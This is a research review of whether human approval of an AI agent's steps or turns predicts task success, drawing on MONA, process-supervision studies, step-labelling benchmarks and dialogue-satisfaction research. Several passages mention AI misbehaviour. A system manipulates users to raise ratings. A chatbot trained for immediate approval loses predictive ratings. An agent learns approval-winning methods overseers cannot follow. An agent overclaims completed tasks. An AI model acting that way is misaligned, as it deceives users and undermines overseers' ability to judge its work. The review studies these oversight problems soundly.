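# Does Human Approval of an AI Agent's Steps Predict Whether the Task Succeeds?

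## What does it mean for step approval to predict task success?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, to carry out a task. It takes an action and uses the response to choose the next one, often dozens of times. People can judge individual actions along the way or check the finished result. Judging actions is attractive because it may catch a mistake before it does damage, and because many results are slow or costly to check. But it helps only to the extent that approval of the actions predicts whether the task succeeds.

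Suppose an online shop's checkout sometimes applies a discount code twice, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code for the word "discount", opens the file it finds, changes a function to ignore repeated codes, runs the shop's tests, which pass, and reports that the bug is gone. Each of these five actions, including the accompanying message and any tool call, is a step. The whole attempt is a run, and the record of the steps and of what the environment returned (search results, file contents, test output) is the run's trajectory. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. If the programmer now writes that customers on phones still get the double discount, a second turn begins. The outcome label records whether the run achieved the task, as judged by tests, fixed rules, a person or another model. If the run had ended with the agent's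 report, the right label would have been "failed", because the mobile checkout had its own copy of the function, which the agent had not fixed, even though a programmer watching the run might well have approved all five steps.

The boundary between steps is partly a convention. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents by approval, ends a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. The paper advises designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

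### Origins of the question

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around the approval of actions instead of around goals. His essay *Approval directed agents*, copied on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* shortens this rule to picking the action that the human operator would consider good "upon reflection". Christiano acknowledged that the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. At chess, for example, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if they are not. Giving Hugh more time, assistants and computers, or having him rate very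 small decisions, would partly overcome this limit. But Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical and can run for hours over a trivial choice. People who approve the steps of real agents usually have far less time, so their approval could be a much weaker predictor of task success than his.

Machine-learning researchers reached the same question while studying how to train models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes outcome-based feedback, which supervises the final result, from process-based feedback, which supervises each step. This DeepMind study was the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task, grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder mathematics. The steps in both studies are lines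 of written reasoning, though Uesato and colleagues note that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions. They also caution that their results may not hold in other domains. In mathematics, a wrong line usually makes the answer wrong, so judgments of steps and of results tend to agree. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates a user who then reports higher satisfaction.

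### Permission, rating and correctness

"Approval" covers at least three acts. Permission is consent to an action, as when a coding agent asks to run a command and the user clicks "yes". The user is deciding whether the action is acceptable, so a harmless but useless search deserves a "yes". A quality rating, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, reflects how good the step seemed to the rater, who may be responding to its clarity or tone as much as to its substance. A correctness label is a judgment of whether the step was right, usually made by an annotator who follows written criteria.

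People can permit, rate and label the same step and judge it differently each time. The programmer in the example may permit the edit to the discount function because she can undo it, give it four stars for the tidy explanation, and label it incomplete once she remembers the mobile checkout. A finding about permissions therefore can't be applied to ratings or labels without further evidence.

Correctness labels also differ in what they count as neutral. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts mark each step of tool-using agents as +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Trying a valid web address that returns an error page gets a 0, since the agent could not have known it would fail. Lightman and colleagues also used three labels, but their neutral label marks ambiguous steps,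 such as a line that is technically valid but subtly misleading. They left open whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. Calculating a single approval rate requires deciding this, and the choice can change the rate considerably for exploratory agents, which take many steps that don't advance the task.

### Foresight and hindsight

A person makes a foresight judgment of a step before its consequences appear, and a hindsight judgment after seeing the rest of the run or the right answer. The programmer makes a foresight judgment when she approves the edit as it happens. When she reviews it again after the complaint about phones, she makes a hindsight judgment, which depends on the outcome it was supposed to predict.

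The human step labels in the three studies above are hindsight labels in this sense. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the reference solution and asked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues showed annotators the correct answer next to the problem. Fan and colleagues supplied official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. They also added an error-propagation rule, under which every step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to an independent subtask. Under that rule, running the shop's tests after a bad edit could count as a bad step, even though a careful programmer would run them. There are good reasons for these choices, mainly consistency between annotators, but they also build part of the association between steps and outcomes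 into the labels.

Some definitions of a correct step guarantee that step labels predict the outcome perfectly. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) bases its formal definition on two axioms: the final answer is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is incorrect. Researchers can also compute step labels from outcomes. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) does this with Monte Carlo scores, which generally estimate how often attempts that continue from a given step succeed. When people inspected 450 of the resulting labels, they changed 46, about 10%. Human judgments and computed labels therefore mostly agreed in that setting, although the inspectors started from the computed labels, which may have biased them towards agreeing.

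*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings that the same people gave before and after learning the outcome, using 200 online participants and two shopping chatbots. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution, without seeing the product details. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated again. For the chatbot whose training had rewarded immediate satisfaction, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and the first ratings had no significant correlation with how well the purchase had served the participant. For the chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, the average barely changed (3.69 and 3.71), and the first ratings did correlate with the result. Participants rated whole shopping conversations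 rather than an agent's individual steps, but the comparison suggests that how well approval predicts success before the outcome is known depends on the system being judged as well as on the judge, and that training a system to win approval can remove that predictive value.

Christiano allowed his overseer "the benefit of hindsight", but he also saw that judging with hindsight can reward reckless choices, so it is not always the better basis for approval. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives full marks to whatever turns out best and nothing to any other choice, Arthur maximises his expected score by driving across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best choice and the score doesn't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano's remedies were to reward the action that was best given what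 Arthur knew, and to penalise crossing a bridge that collapses far more than needless caution.

Farquhar and colleagues go further and want overseers to ignore observed consequences entirely when approving actions, since an agent that earns approval through results may learn to get those results in ways its overseer does not understand. They describe a range of approaches. The most cautious overseer approves an action if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A more permissive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. A still more permissive approach is to play out the rest of the task in a simulator, and the most permissive is to watch the real run finish. Overseers who rely on foresight will reject good steps that nobody understands yet. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which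 looked like a blunder to top players and proved to be brilliant.

### Prediction as a two-by-two table

Approval predicts success if approved runs succeed more often than other runs. Checking this requires a rule for combining the step judgments into one judgment of the run. Under the simplest rule, a run is approved if the judge approved every step. Lightman and colleagues use a graded version of this rule. Their automatic judge is a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score the run. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. Other rules use the number or share of good steps, and they can rank the same runs differently.

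Here is an invented example with the simple rule. An agent makes 200 runs, and a reviewer judges every step as it happens.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved every step | 108 | 56 | 164 |
| Reviewer rejected at least one step | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that succeed, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The false approval rate is the share of failed runs that the reviewer nevertheless approved, 56 of 80, or 70%. (The share of approved runs that failed is a different quantity, 56 of 164, or 34%.) The likelihood ratio compares how often approval occurs in successful runs and in failed ones:

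likelihood ratio = (108 / 120) ÷ (56 / 80) = 0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.29

A ratio of 1 would mean that approval is uninformative. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of success before the review gives the odds after approval. The odds before the review were 120 to 80, or 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.29 is about 1.93, which corresponds to a 66% chance of success. So although the reviewer approved 90% of the successful runs, her approval raised the chance of success only from 60% to 66%. Her rejections were more informative. She rejected 10% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, a ratio of one third, so a rejection lowered the chance of success from 60% to 33%.

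The chance that an approved run succeeds also depends on how hard the tasks are and how often the reviewer approves failures. On harder tasks, where only 20% of runs succeed, the same reviewer's approval would raise the chance of success only to about 24%. With the original tasks and a false approval rate of 10% instead of 70%, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and an approved run would succeed 93% of the time. Most of the value of approval comes from how rarely reviewers approve failures, and a study that reports only how often people approve good work omits that rate.

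Published data often fill only part of the table. To measure reasoning errors in their finished systems, Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps of solutions whose final answers were correct. In one system trained on final answers alone, 19.8% of those solutions contained a wrong step. One solution reached the right number of face masks by claiming that there are two days in a day. These are successes that a careful judge would reject, so they belong in the left-hand column and can't give a false approval rate. Most of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues showed labelers were wrong ones that their automatic judge had rated highly. This selection makes the labels more informative for training, but the sample doesn't reflect how often the generator succeeds or how it ordinarily fails. Mistakes in the outcome labels also distort the table by putting runs in the wrong column.

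### Across agents, across tasks, across repeated runs

Even a complete table can mislead if it pools runs from different agents. Approval and success may rise together merely because stronger agents write cleaner steps and also finish more tasks. Such a table helps to choose an agent, but average success rates would do that as well. Pooling can also weaken or reverse the association. In the data of Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did well on both step correctness and task success, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had the lowest success rate of the five agents and still a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make more errors.

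Pooling tasks raises a similar problem, because an easy task tends to produce both good-looking steps and success. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. A reviewer who recognises the hard task approves every run of the easy one and no run of the hard one. Over the twenty runs, she has approved nine of ten successes and one of ten failures, a likelihood ratio of 9. Yet she has learned nothing from the steps, and she treats successes and failures of the same task alike. The standard of a "good" run also varies between kinds of task. In the benchmark of Fan and colleagues, experts marked 64.3% of the steps in failed runs as correct on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and 27.1% on GAIA, a test built largely on web research.

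Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task rules out both explanations. The agent's general ability and the task's difficulty are the same in every run, so if approval still separates successes from failures, it must reflect something that happened in the particular run. This comparison also matches a user's situation after a run, when she knows which agent she chose and what she asked it to do, and wants to know whether it worked this time. It still requires foresight judgments, because a judge who has seen the answer can sort the runs perfectly without learning anything from the steps.

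Few datasets have human labels for the steps of several attempts by the same agent at the same task. Lightman and colleagues come close in mathematics, where a single model generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem, but a reward model trained on human labels judged those solutions instead of a person. Fan and colleagues have human labels on real tool use, but they kept only one run from each of five agents on each of 200 tasks, so an agent's attempts at the same task can't be compared.

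## Do expert labels on single steps track the outcome of the run?

Expert labels on steps do track the outcome, but how closely depends on the kind of task and the rules the experts follow. The fullest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, whose experts labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. Five agents each attempted 50 tasks from each of four existing benchmarks: GAIA (research questions), BFCL (function calling), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (serving a customer while following written policies). The researchers picked tasks that differed as much as possible from one another, so the success rates don't describe everyday use.

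Two experts labelled each run independently. Every expert had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a qualifying test. The two gave the same label (correct, neutral or wrong) to 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.767. At that kappa, the agreement expected by chance alone is about 53% of steps, largely because most steps were correct.

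| Task set | Successful runs (of 250) | Correct steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 161 | 82.3% | 25.5% | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 83 | 80.9% | 27.1% | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL | 102 | 91.8% | 64.3% | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-Bench | 126 | 89.3% | 47.3% | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The remaining steps were neutral. On all four task sets, correct steps were more common in successful runs than in failed runs, but the difference was about twice as large on the two question-answering sets as on BFCL. Failed runs on BFCL contained roughly two correct steps for every wrong one, so a reviewer who checked only a few steps could easily have missed the errors.

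*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) describes step correctness and task success as "orthogonal". It studied agents that operate desktop software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Its annotators labelled 346 key actions, deliberately including bad actions from successful runs and good actions from failed ones. "Orthogonal" is too strong, because the paper defines a correct step as one that raises the chance of success, so runs with more correct steps should succeed more often, other things being equal. The examples do show that a run can succeed despite a bad step or fail despite a good one. They can't show how often either happens, because the annotators picked steps for their importance and favoured bad actions that looked reasonable.

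### What one label is worth

The figures of Fan and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much a single label should change a reviewer's estimate. On BFCL, 102 of 250 runs succeeded, or about 41%. Suppose a reviewer picks a run at random, looks at one of its steps, also picked at random, and learns what label the experts gave it. The likelihood ratios are:

correct step: 0.918 ÷ 0.643 ≈ 1.43

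wrong step: 0.038 ÷ 0.319 ≈ 0.12

The odds of success beforehand are 102 to 148, or 0.69. After a correct step they become 0.69 × 1.43 ≈ 0.98, a chance of about 50%. After a wrong step they fall to 0.69 × 0.12 ≈ 0.08, a chance of about 8%. The same calculation for the other task sets gives the following.

| Task set | Chance of success before | After one correct step | After one wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
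| HotpotQA | 64% | 85% | 28% |
| GAIA | 33% | 60% | 9% |
| BFCL | 41% | 50% | 8% |
| τ²-Bench | 50% | 66% | 14% |

On HotpotQA, BFCL and τ²-Bench, a wrong step changes the estimated chance of success more than a correct one does, because wrong steps are rarer in successful runs than correct steps are in failed ones. GAIA has the same difference in rarity, but its chance of success starts at only 33% and has less room to fall, so a correct step changes it slightly more (27 percentage points against 24). An expert's objection to a step is therefore usually more informative than an expert's approval, at least when the expert has the kind of information these annotators had.

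The calculation treats the step as a random draw, but a real reviewer sees steps in order, and approval of the first step may mean something different from approval of the last. The result also depends on how the step is drawn. Failed runs on GAIA were almost twice as long as successful ones (7.8 steps on average against 4.0), so a step drawn from all GAIA steps comes from a successful run only about 20% of the time. With a starting chance of 20% instead of 33%, one correct step raises the chance of success to about 43% instead of 60%.

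The reviewer also cannot multiply the ratios of successive steps, because multiplication is valid only if, among runs with the same outcome, the label of one step carries no information about the label of the next. On BFCL, multiplying would give ten correct steps a ratio of about 35 and a 96% chance of success. But suppose that every run contained either only correct steps or none, and that 64.3% of failed runs and 91.8% of successful runs contained only correct steps. The shares in the first table would be the same, but ten correct steps would be no stronger evidence of success than one, and the chance of success would stay at 50%.

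Real runs fall between these extremes. An agent that understands the task at one step usually understands it at the next, and one that has gone wrong often stays wrong. Counting the failed runs that contain no wrong step would help show how well approval of a whole run predicts success. The average shares don't give that number, but anyone could count it in the labels that Fan and colleagues released.

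### How the labelling rules widen the gap

Part of the gap between successful and failed runs comes from what the annotators had in front of them, namely official solutions and the suggestions of three language models. The suggestions seem to be the smaller worry. The annotators' final labels matched those of each model on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so they were not simply copying. Fan and colleagues also had a separate group relabel 100 randomly chosen runs without the suggestions, and the new labels agreed with the originals on 84.06% of steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions made the work easier without biasing it much. That reading is plausible, since a fresh group of people would probably have agreed a little less often anyway. But they report no comparable test without the official solutions, which are the more obvious source of hindsight. (Whether people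 can spot a failure without the answer is a separate question.)

Fan and colleagues don't say whether the benchmarks' own scoring or the annotators determined which runs succeeded. If the annotators did, the same people judged both the steps and the outcomes.

The error-propagation rule probably matters more than the suggestions. Suppose an agent has to find the population of the town where a novelist was born. At the third of eight steps, it confuses her with another writer of the same name, and it then looks up the wrong town without making any further mistakes. Under the rule, the third step and the five that depend on it are all wrong, so only 25% of the steps are correct. If each step were judged on its own, seven of the eight would look fine. If the agent had noticed the confusion at the fourth step, the wrong labels would have ended there and the run might have succeeded. The same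 mistake therefore adds many more wrong labels to a failed run than to a successful one.

A rough bound shows how much this rule could matter. The average failed run on GAIA had 7.8 steps, of which about 4.9 were labelled wrong. If only one of those was an original mistake and the others were competent steps that inherited it, labelling each step on its own merits would raise the share of correct steps in failed runs from 27% to about 77%, close to the 81% in successful runs. This is an extreme case, and many failed runs probably contain several independent mistakes. Still, the published shares are compatible with a much smaller gap than the table suggests. They also don't support Fan and colleagues' inference that runs fail through an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single one, because under this rule a single early mistake can produce the same high share of wrong steps.

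The rule may also help explain why BFCL looks different. A round of interaction there ends as soon as the agent does anything other than call a tool, which makes failed runs shorter than successful ones and leaves fewer steps for an error to spread to.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft made the opposite choice in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They score a run on a list of criteria, worded so that an early mistake doesn't lower the score on later ones, and they don't deduct points for obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart without logging in gets full marks for process, although the user ends up with nothing. Such a score will predict the outcome less well, because it is designed to measure how well the agent worked given its circumstances.

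Approving steps as they happen is closer to this second way of scoring. If the reviewer doesn't notice that the agent has confused the two novelists, she has no reason to object to the five lookups that follow. Her approvals would then differ less between successful and failed runs than the experts' labels do.

Hindsight can affect labels even more when their purpose is to diagnose failures. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, followed different instructions depending on the outcome. In successful runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. In failed runs, they worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the problem. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well on the critical step (a kappa of 0.73 on a 15% sample). This is a sensible way to find causes, but the labels can't be used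 to measure how well step labels predict outcomes, because the annotators looked for fatal errors only in runs they knew had failed.

### Agents that stop early

The association between correct steps and task success can reverse when one compares agents instead of runs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the weakest agent in Fan and colleagues' data, kept a relatively high share of correct steps by stopping early on hard tasks, which they call "fail-fast" behavior.

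Suppose two agents attempt the same hard task, and each takes three correct steps before making a mistake. One stops there, so three of its four steps (75%) are correct. The other takes six more steps that build on the mistake, so three of its ten steps (30%) are correct. Both fail after getting equally far, and their percentages differ only because one kept going longer after its mistake. That agent may be the better one to use, because it had six more chances to notice the problem and recover.

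A score based on the share of approved steps therefore rewards giving up. It also misses omissions, since a reviewer can't disapprove of a step the agent never took. When Fan and colleagues evaluate language models as judges of steps, they also test whether the model identifies the first wrong step. This measure avoids the first problem because it doesn't depend on how long the run continued after the mistake. To compare agents, evaluators can instead fix in advance what the task requires and measure how much of it each agent has done.

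### Where the first error falls

On HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors came at the first step, often because the agent called a tool with invalid syntax or started without a workable plan for finding the information. On τ²-Bench, first errors tended to come later. The agents usually called the right tools at the start, then broke a policy or misunderstood a new requirement from the customer.

How well an approval predicts the outcome therefore depends on when it is given. On GAIA, a sound first step rules out a common cause of failure. On τ²-Bench, even most failed runs begin with sound steps, so approval of those steps is weak evidence of success. A reviewer who stops watching after the opening steps will miss the later ones, where most failed runs go wrong.

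Coding agents seem to make their fatal mistakes well before there are visible signs of trouble. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. A language model drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each full run and decided the final labels. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, by step 7. Half of the runs were past recovery by about step 12, meaning the agent never corrected itself afterwards, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of trouble. The decisive error need not be the first error in the run, so these positions aren't directly comparable with those of Fan and colleagues. They do suggest that a reviewer who waits for visible signs will often approve many steps after the run has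 gone wrong.

Finding the first error is difficult even for a judge that can see the whole run. Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. The best one matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but it located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of runs, the models' accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points.

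In the same experiment, models that labelled steps more accurately also judged outcomes more accurately, with a correlation of 0.81. This correlation is between two skills of the judging models, so it doesn't show that runs with better steps succeed more often. It also doesn't show whether a model with both skills can pick the best of eight attempts, which the researchers tested separately.

### Exploratory steps

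Neutral steps made up between 3% and 10% of the steps in each group of runs, and they were not consistently related to the outcome. On HotpotQA they were more than twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones (9.9% against 3.7%). On BFCL they were slightly more common in successful runs (4.3% against 3.9%), so a neutral step there barely changes the estimate of whether the run succeeded.

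Neutral, exploratory steps are hard to judge because their value depends on what happens next. Suppose an agent searches for a company's annual report and finds only a press release. If the press release names the subsidiary that the agent needs, the search was useful. If it leads nowhere, the search was a reasonable attempt that achieved little. If the agent has already run the same search twice, running it again is a mistake. The language models that Fan and colleagues tested had more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or wrong ones, and most often called them correct. The researchers point out that the value of a neutral step may become clear only later, for instance when the agent uses what it found. Yet they instructed the models to judge each step only on the information available at the time. It is reasonable to judge a step either by what follows or by what was known at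 the time, but the two approaches can give an exploratory step different labels.

People also seem to struggle with these steps. In pilot studies, annotators were less consistent on GAIA and τ²-Bench, where tool use is complex, so Fan and colleagues gave them reference material. The *CUARewardBench* annotators mostly left out redundant actions because these did less harm than wrong ones and were much harder to identify reliably.

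A reviewer who approves steps in advance will usually accept exploratory ones, since a search takes little time and might help. Her approval rate will therefore be high on tasks that need a lot of exploration, whether or not the exploration finds anything useful.

### Progress towards subgoals

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia instead had annotators judge what each step contributed to a fixed list of subgoals, for agents that operate Linux desktops. The team divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which could begin only when the previous one was done. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. The annotators had experience with this kind of agent and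 were not allowed to use language models. Each task took them 5 to 20 hours.

A reviewer first labelled each run without seeing the annotator's work, so Wang and colleagues could measure agreement on each question. Kappa was high on all four, at 0.987 for the subgoal being attempted, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. The two lower values are for the questions that require some judgment about the future. A subgoal can look impossible until the agent opens the right submenu and finds the option it needs. If the agent adds a new function to a program but introduces a bug, one annotator can reasonably see progress where another does not. Completion is easier to agree on because it describes a state that has been reached. An approver's decision is close to the progress question, on which people agree less than on completion.

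"Progress" in this study is also narrower than "correct". A step makes progress only if it visibly changes the state of the computer, so checking one's work usually doesn't count, even when it's prudent. By this standard, 59.8% of steps made progress.

The human labels show how progress relates to completion for subgoals, but not for whole tasks. Agents completed 65.3% of all subgoals, made progress on another 8.4% without finishing them, attempted 3.1% without making any progress (most of these were infeasible), and never attempted 23.1%. They completed 85% of the subgoals they attempted and 89% of those on which they made some progress. Knowing that an agent made progress therefore adds little to knowing that it started, mainly because agents also made progress on 73% of the subgoals they attempted but failed to complete. The likelihood ratio of progress for completion is about 1.37, similar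 to that of a correct step on BFCL. Part of this small association is true by definition, because a step that completes a subgoal automatically counts as progress.

Agents never attempted two thirds of the uncompleted subgoals, so there were no bad steps for an annotator to find. Agents that stop early look good for the same reason, but here the problem doesn't depend on any rule for propagating errors.

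Comparisons between agents give a similar result, although a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled the steps. Across the 14 agents that Wang and colleagues tested, those with a higher share of steps that made progress also tended to complete a higher share of tasks, with a correlation of about 0.78 calculated from the published figures. But some pairs of agents depart widely from this pattern.

| Agent | Steps that made progress | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Steps per task |
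|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.9% | 74.8% | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80.0% | 32.1% | 49 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.7% | 28.9% | 201 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 65.4% | 10.2% | 32 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B made progress in almost the same share of their steps, yet one completed more than twice as many tasks as the other. Qwen 3.6 27B took the fewest steps and made progress in about two thirds of them, but completed only a tenth of the tasks. MiniMax M3 took more than six times as many steps and made progress in only half of them, but completed almost three times as many tasks.

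These figures need some caution, because progress is one of the things the model judged less well. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, the model scored 74.7 for progress, while an independent human reviewer scored 94.1. The gap was much smaller for completion, where the model scored 94.3 and the reviewer 97.6. The human labels also don't independently check the outcome, since a task counts as complete when all its feasible subgoals do. The study therefore can't show how well approval of steps predicts an independently verified outcome.

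### What users marked on browser agents

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected step labels from members of the public who, unlike expert annotators, had set the tasks they judged. The participants were recruited through the survey platform Prolific, and each submitted a web task that two agents then attempted. Afterwards the participants saw both agents' answers, a written record of the agents' steps and an animation of the browser. They marked individual steps as correct or incorrect, explained what was wrong with the incorrect ones, and voted for the better agent or a tie. The final data cover 109 tasks from 98 people.

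The same user judged the steps and the result, but judged each step against the goal the agent had set itself for that step, not against the task. If an agent decided to look for train times on the wrong website and succeeded in opening it, the step could count as correct. Anupam and colleagues used the step judgments only to find recurring kinds of failure, such as captchas and pop-up banners. They did not test whether the agent with more correct steps was more likely to win the vote or complete the task.

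The votes would have been an imperfect measure of outcome anyway. They record which agent did better, and the researchers discarded votes that rated both agents bad because they wanted to measure partial progress. When they asked new participants to judge 25 of the comparisons, the majority agreed with the original voter only 63.2% of the time. The disagreement was largely about when to call a tie. When ties were excluded and participants had to choose one of the two agents, the majority agreed with the original voter every time.

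One follow-up experiment illustrates how an agent can satisfy its own goals while missing something important. DeepSeek-R1 came first in the users' votes even though it was the only one of the five agents that couldn't process images. The researchers gave the agents 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably displayed a privacy banner. According to a language model that read the records, DeepSeek-R1 never detected the banner, yet it declared 53.75% of the tasks complete, more than any other agent. Some of these claims may have been true, since an agent can read headlines from a page's code without closing a banner. But a user who checked each step against the agent's stated goal would have had no reason to ask about an obstacle the agent never mentioned.

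## Do ratings of conversation turns track whether the task was done?

Ratings of conversation turns seem to track task success only loosely, though few studies measure both. People rate a turn after its steps have been taken, but if the task takes several turns, they don't yet know the final result. The rater is usually the user, who knows what she wanted better than an expert labelling single steps, but may not check whether she got it.

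### Satisfaction with spoken dialogue systems

Researchers first measured this with spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone lines for train times. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula that predicts a user's satisfaction with a conversation from task success and the costs of the dialogue:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Kappa (κ) measures how well the details that the user and the system exchanged, such as the departure city and time, match the details the task required, corrected for chance agreement. Each cᵢ measures something that should be kept low, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Users answer a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict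 their answers.

The original paper demonstrates the method on invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable agents. The fitted weights were 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repair utterances, so satisfaction depended about twice as much on avoiding repairs as on getting the details right. Agent A was more accurate (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its conversations contained 27 repair utterances on average, against about 10 for agent B. Users were more satisfied with B, and the formula also ranked B higher. One user of A got every detail right and still gave the lowest possible score. The invented data are not evidence about real users, but they illustrate how users can be more satisfied with the less successful agent when the more successful one is tedious to use.

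Walker and colleagues warned against applying one set of weights to other agents or tasks, and later tests supported this warning. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the model's predictions were much better for the TOOT system than for the ANNIE system, and that the model could not distinguish between groups of users.

### From single turns to the whole conversation

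Walker and colleagues also proposed using the weights from whole conversations to score parts of them. This assumes that whatever satisfies users overall also makes each part good. They said researchers should test this assumption, which requires ratings of the parts.

*On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) analyses ratings of individual exchanges with a bus information line. In a laboratory, 38 callers made 128 calls and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 as each call went on. Experts (advanced students of computer science and engineering) later listened to the recordings and rated the same exchanges from the caller's point of view. Over 2,897 exchanges, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, partly because every call started at 5 by convention. The result suggests that an outsider can judge a caller's satisfaction fairly well, but it doesn't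 show whether satisfied callers got the right bus times.

Estimating turn ratings from the score a user gives at the end is harder than the reverse. Ultes and colleagues describe an earlier attempt that did hardly better than chance, so a single overall score may not show which turns went well.

*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether estimated turn ratings help predict users' ratings of whole conversations, using 3,129 conversations with Amazon's Alexa. Experts rated each of the 20,167 turns individually, and users rated the conversation when it ended, both from 1 to 5. A model that used features of the conversation predicted the users' ratings with a correlation of 0.60. Adding the average turn rating, as estimated by another model, raised this only to 0.63, which is within the margin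 of error. The best model, which learned to predict both kinds of rating together and could give some turns more weight than others, reached 0.70. These figures are correlations between predicted and actual conversation ratings, not between turn ratings and conversation ratings.

In one published example, the turn ratings average about 3.1, just inside the range that the study counts as satisfactory, yet the user was dissatisfied with the conversation. The user asked about the film *Hustlers* and then tried to find out where it was playing. When the user asked for showings, the system named a cinema and then twice offered *Joker* instead. The experts gave the top rating to five of the twelve turns, but three of those only opened or closed an app. The best model gave slightly more weight to the bad turns and correctly predicted that the user was dissatisfied.

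*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task Oriented Dialogs* also found that averaging turn ratings loses information. Experts judged whole conversations and recorded whether the user had reached the goal. A model trained on those labels estimated conversation quality better than methods that only combined features of individual turns.

Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction would not show whether the task succeeded. Bodigutla and colleagues chose to predict satisfaction because task success ignores frustration along the way and requires knowing the user's goal. In *Understanding User Satisfaction* (2022), a study of recommendation dialogues, overall satisfaction correlated most strongly (0.79) with whether the system aroused the user's interest, but a recommendation can arouse interest and still be a poor choice.

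### Star ratings of a coding agent

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports turn ratings from people using a coding agent for their own work. The study's method, PULSE, ran on a web platform built around OpenHands, an open-source agent, and covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped, the chat window prompted the user to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars. If a user rated several turns in a session, the researchers averaged the ratings. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, or 1,747, and the average session rating was 4.07.

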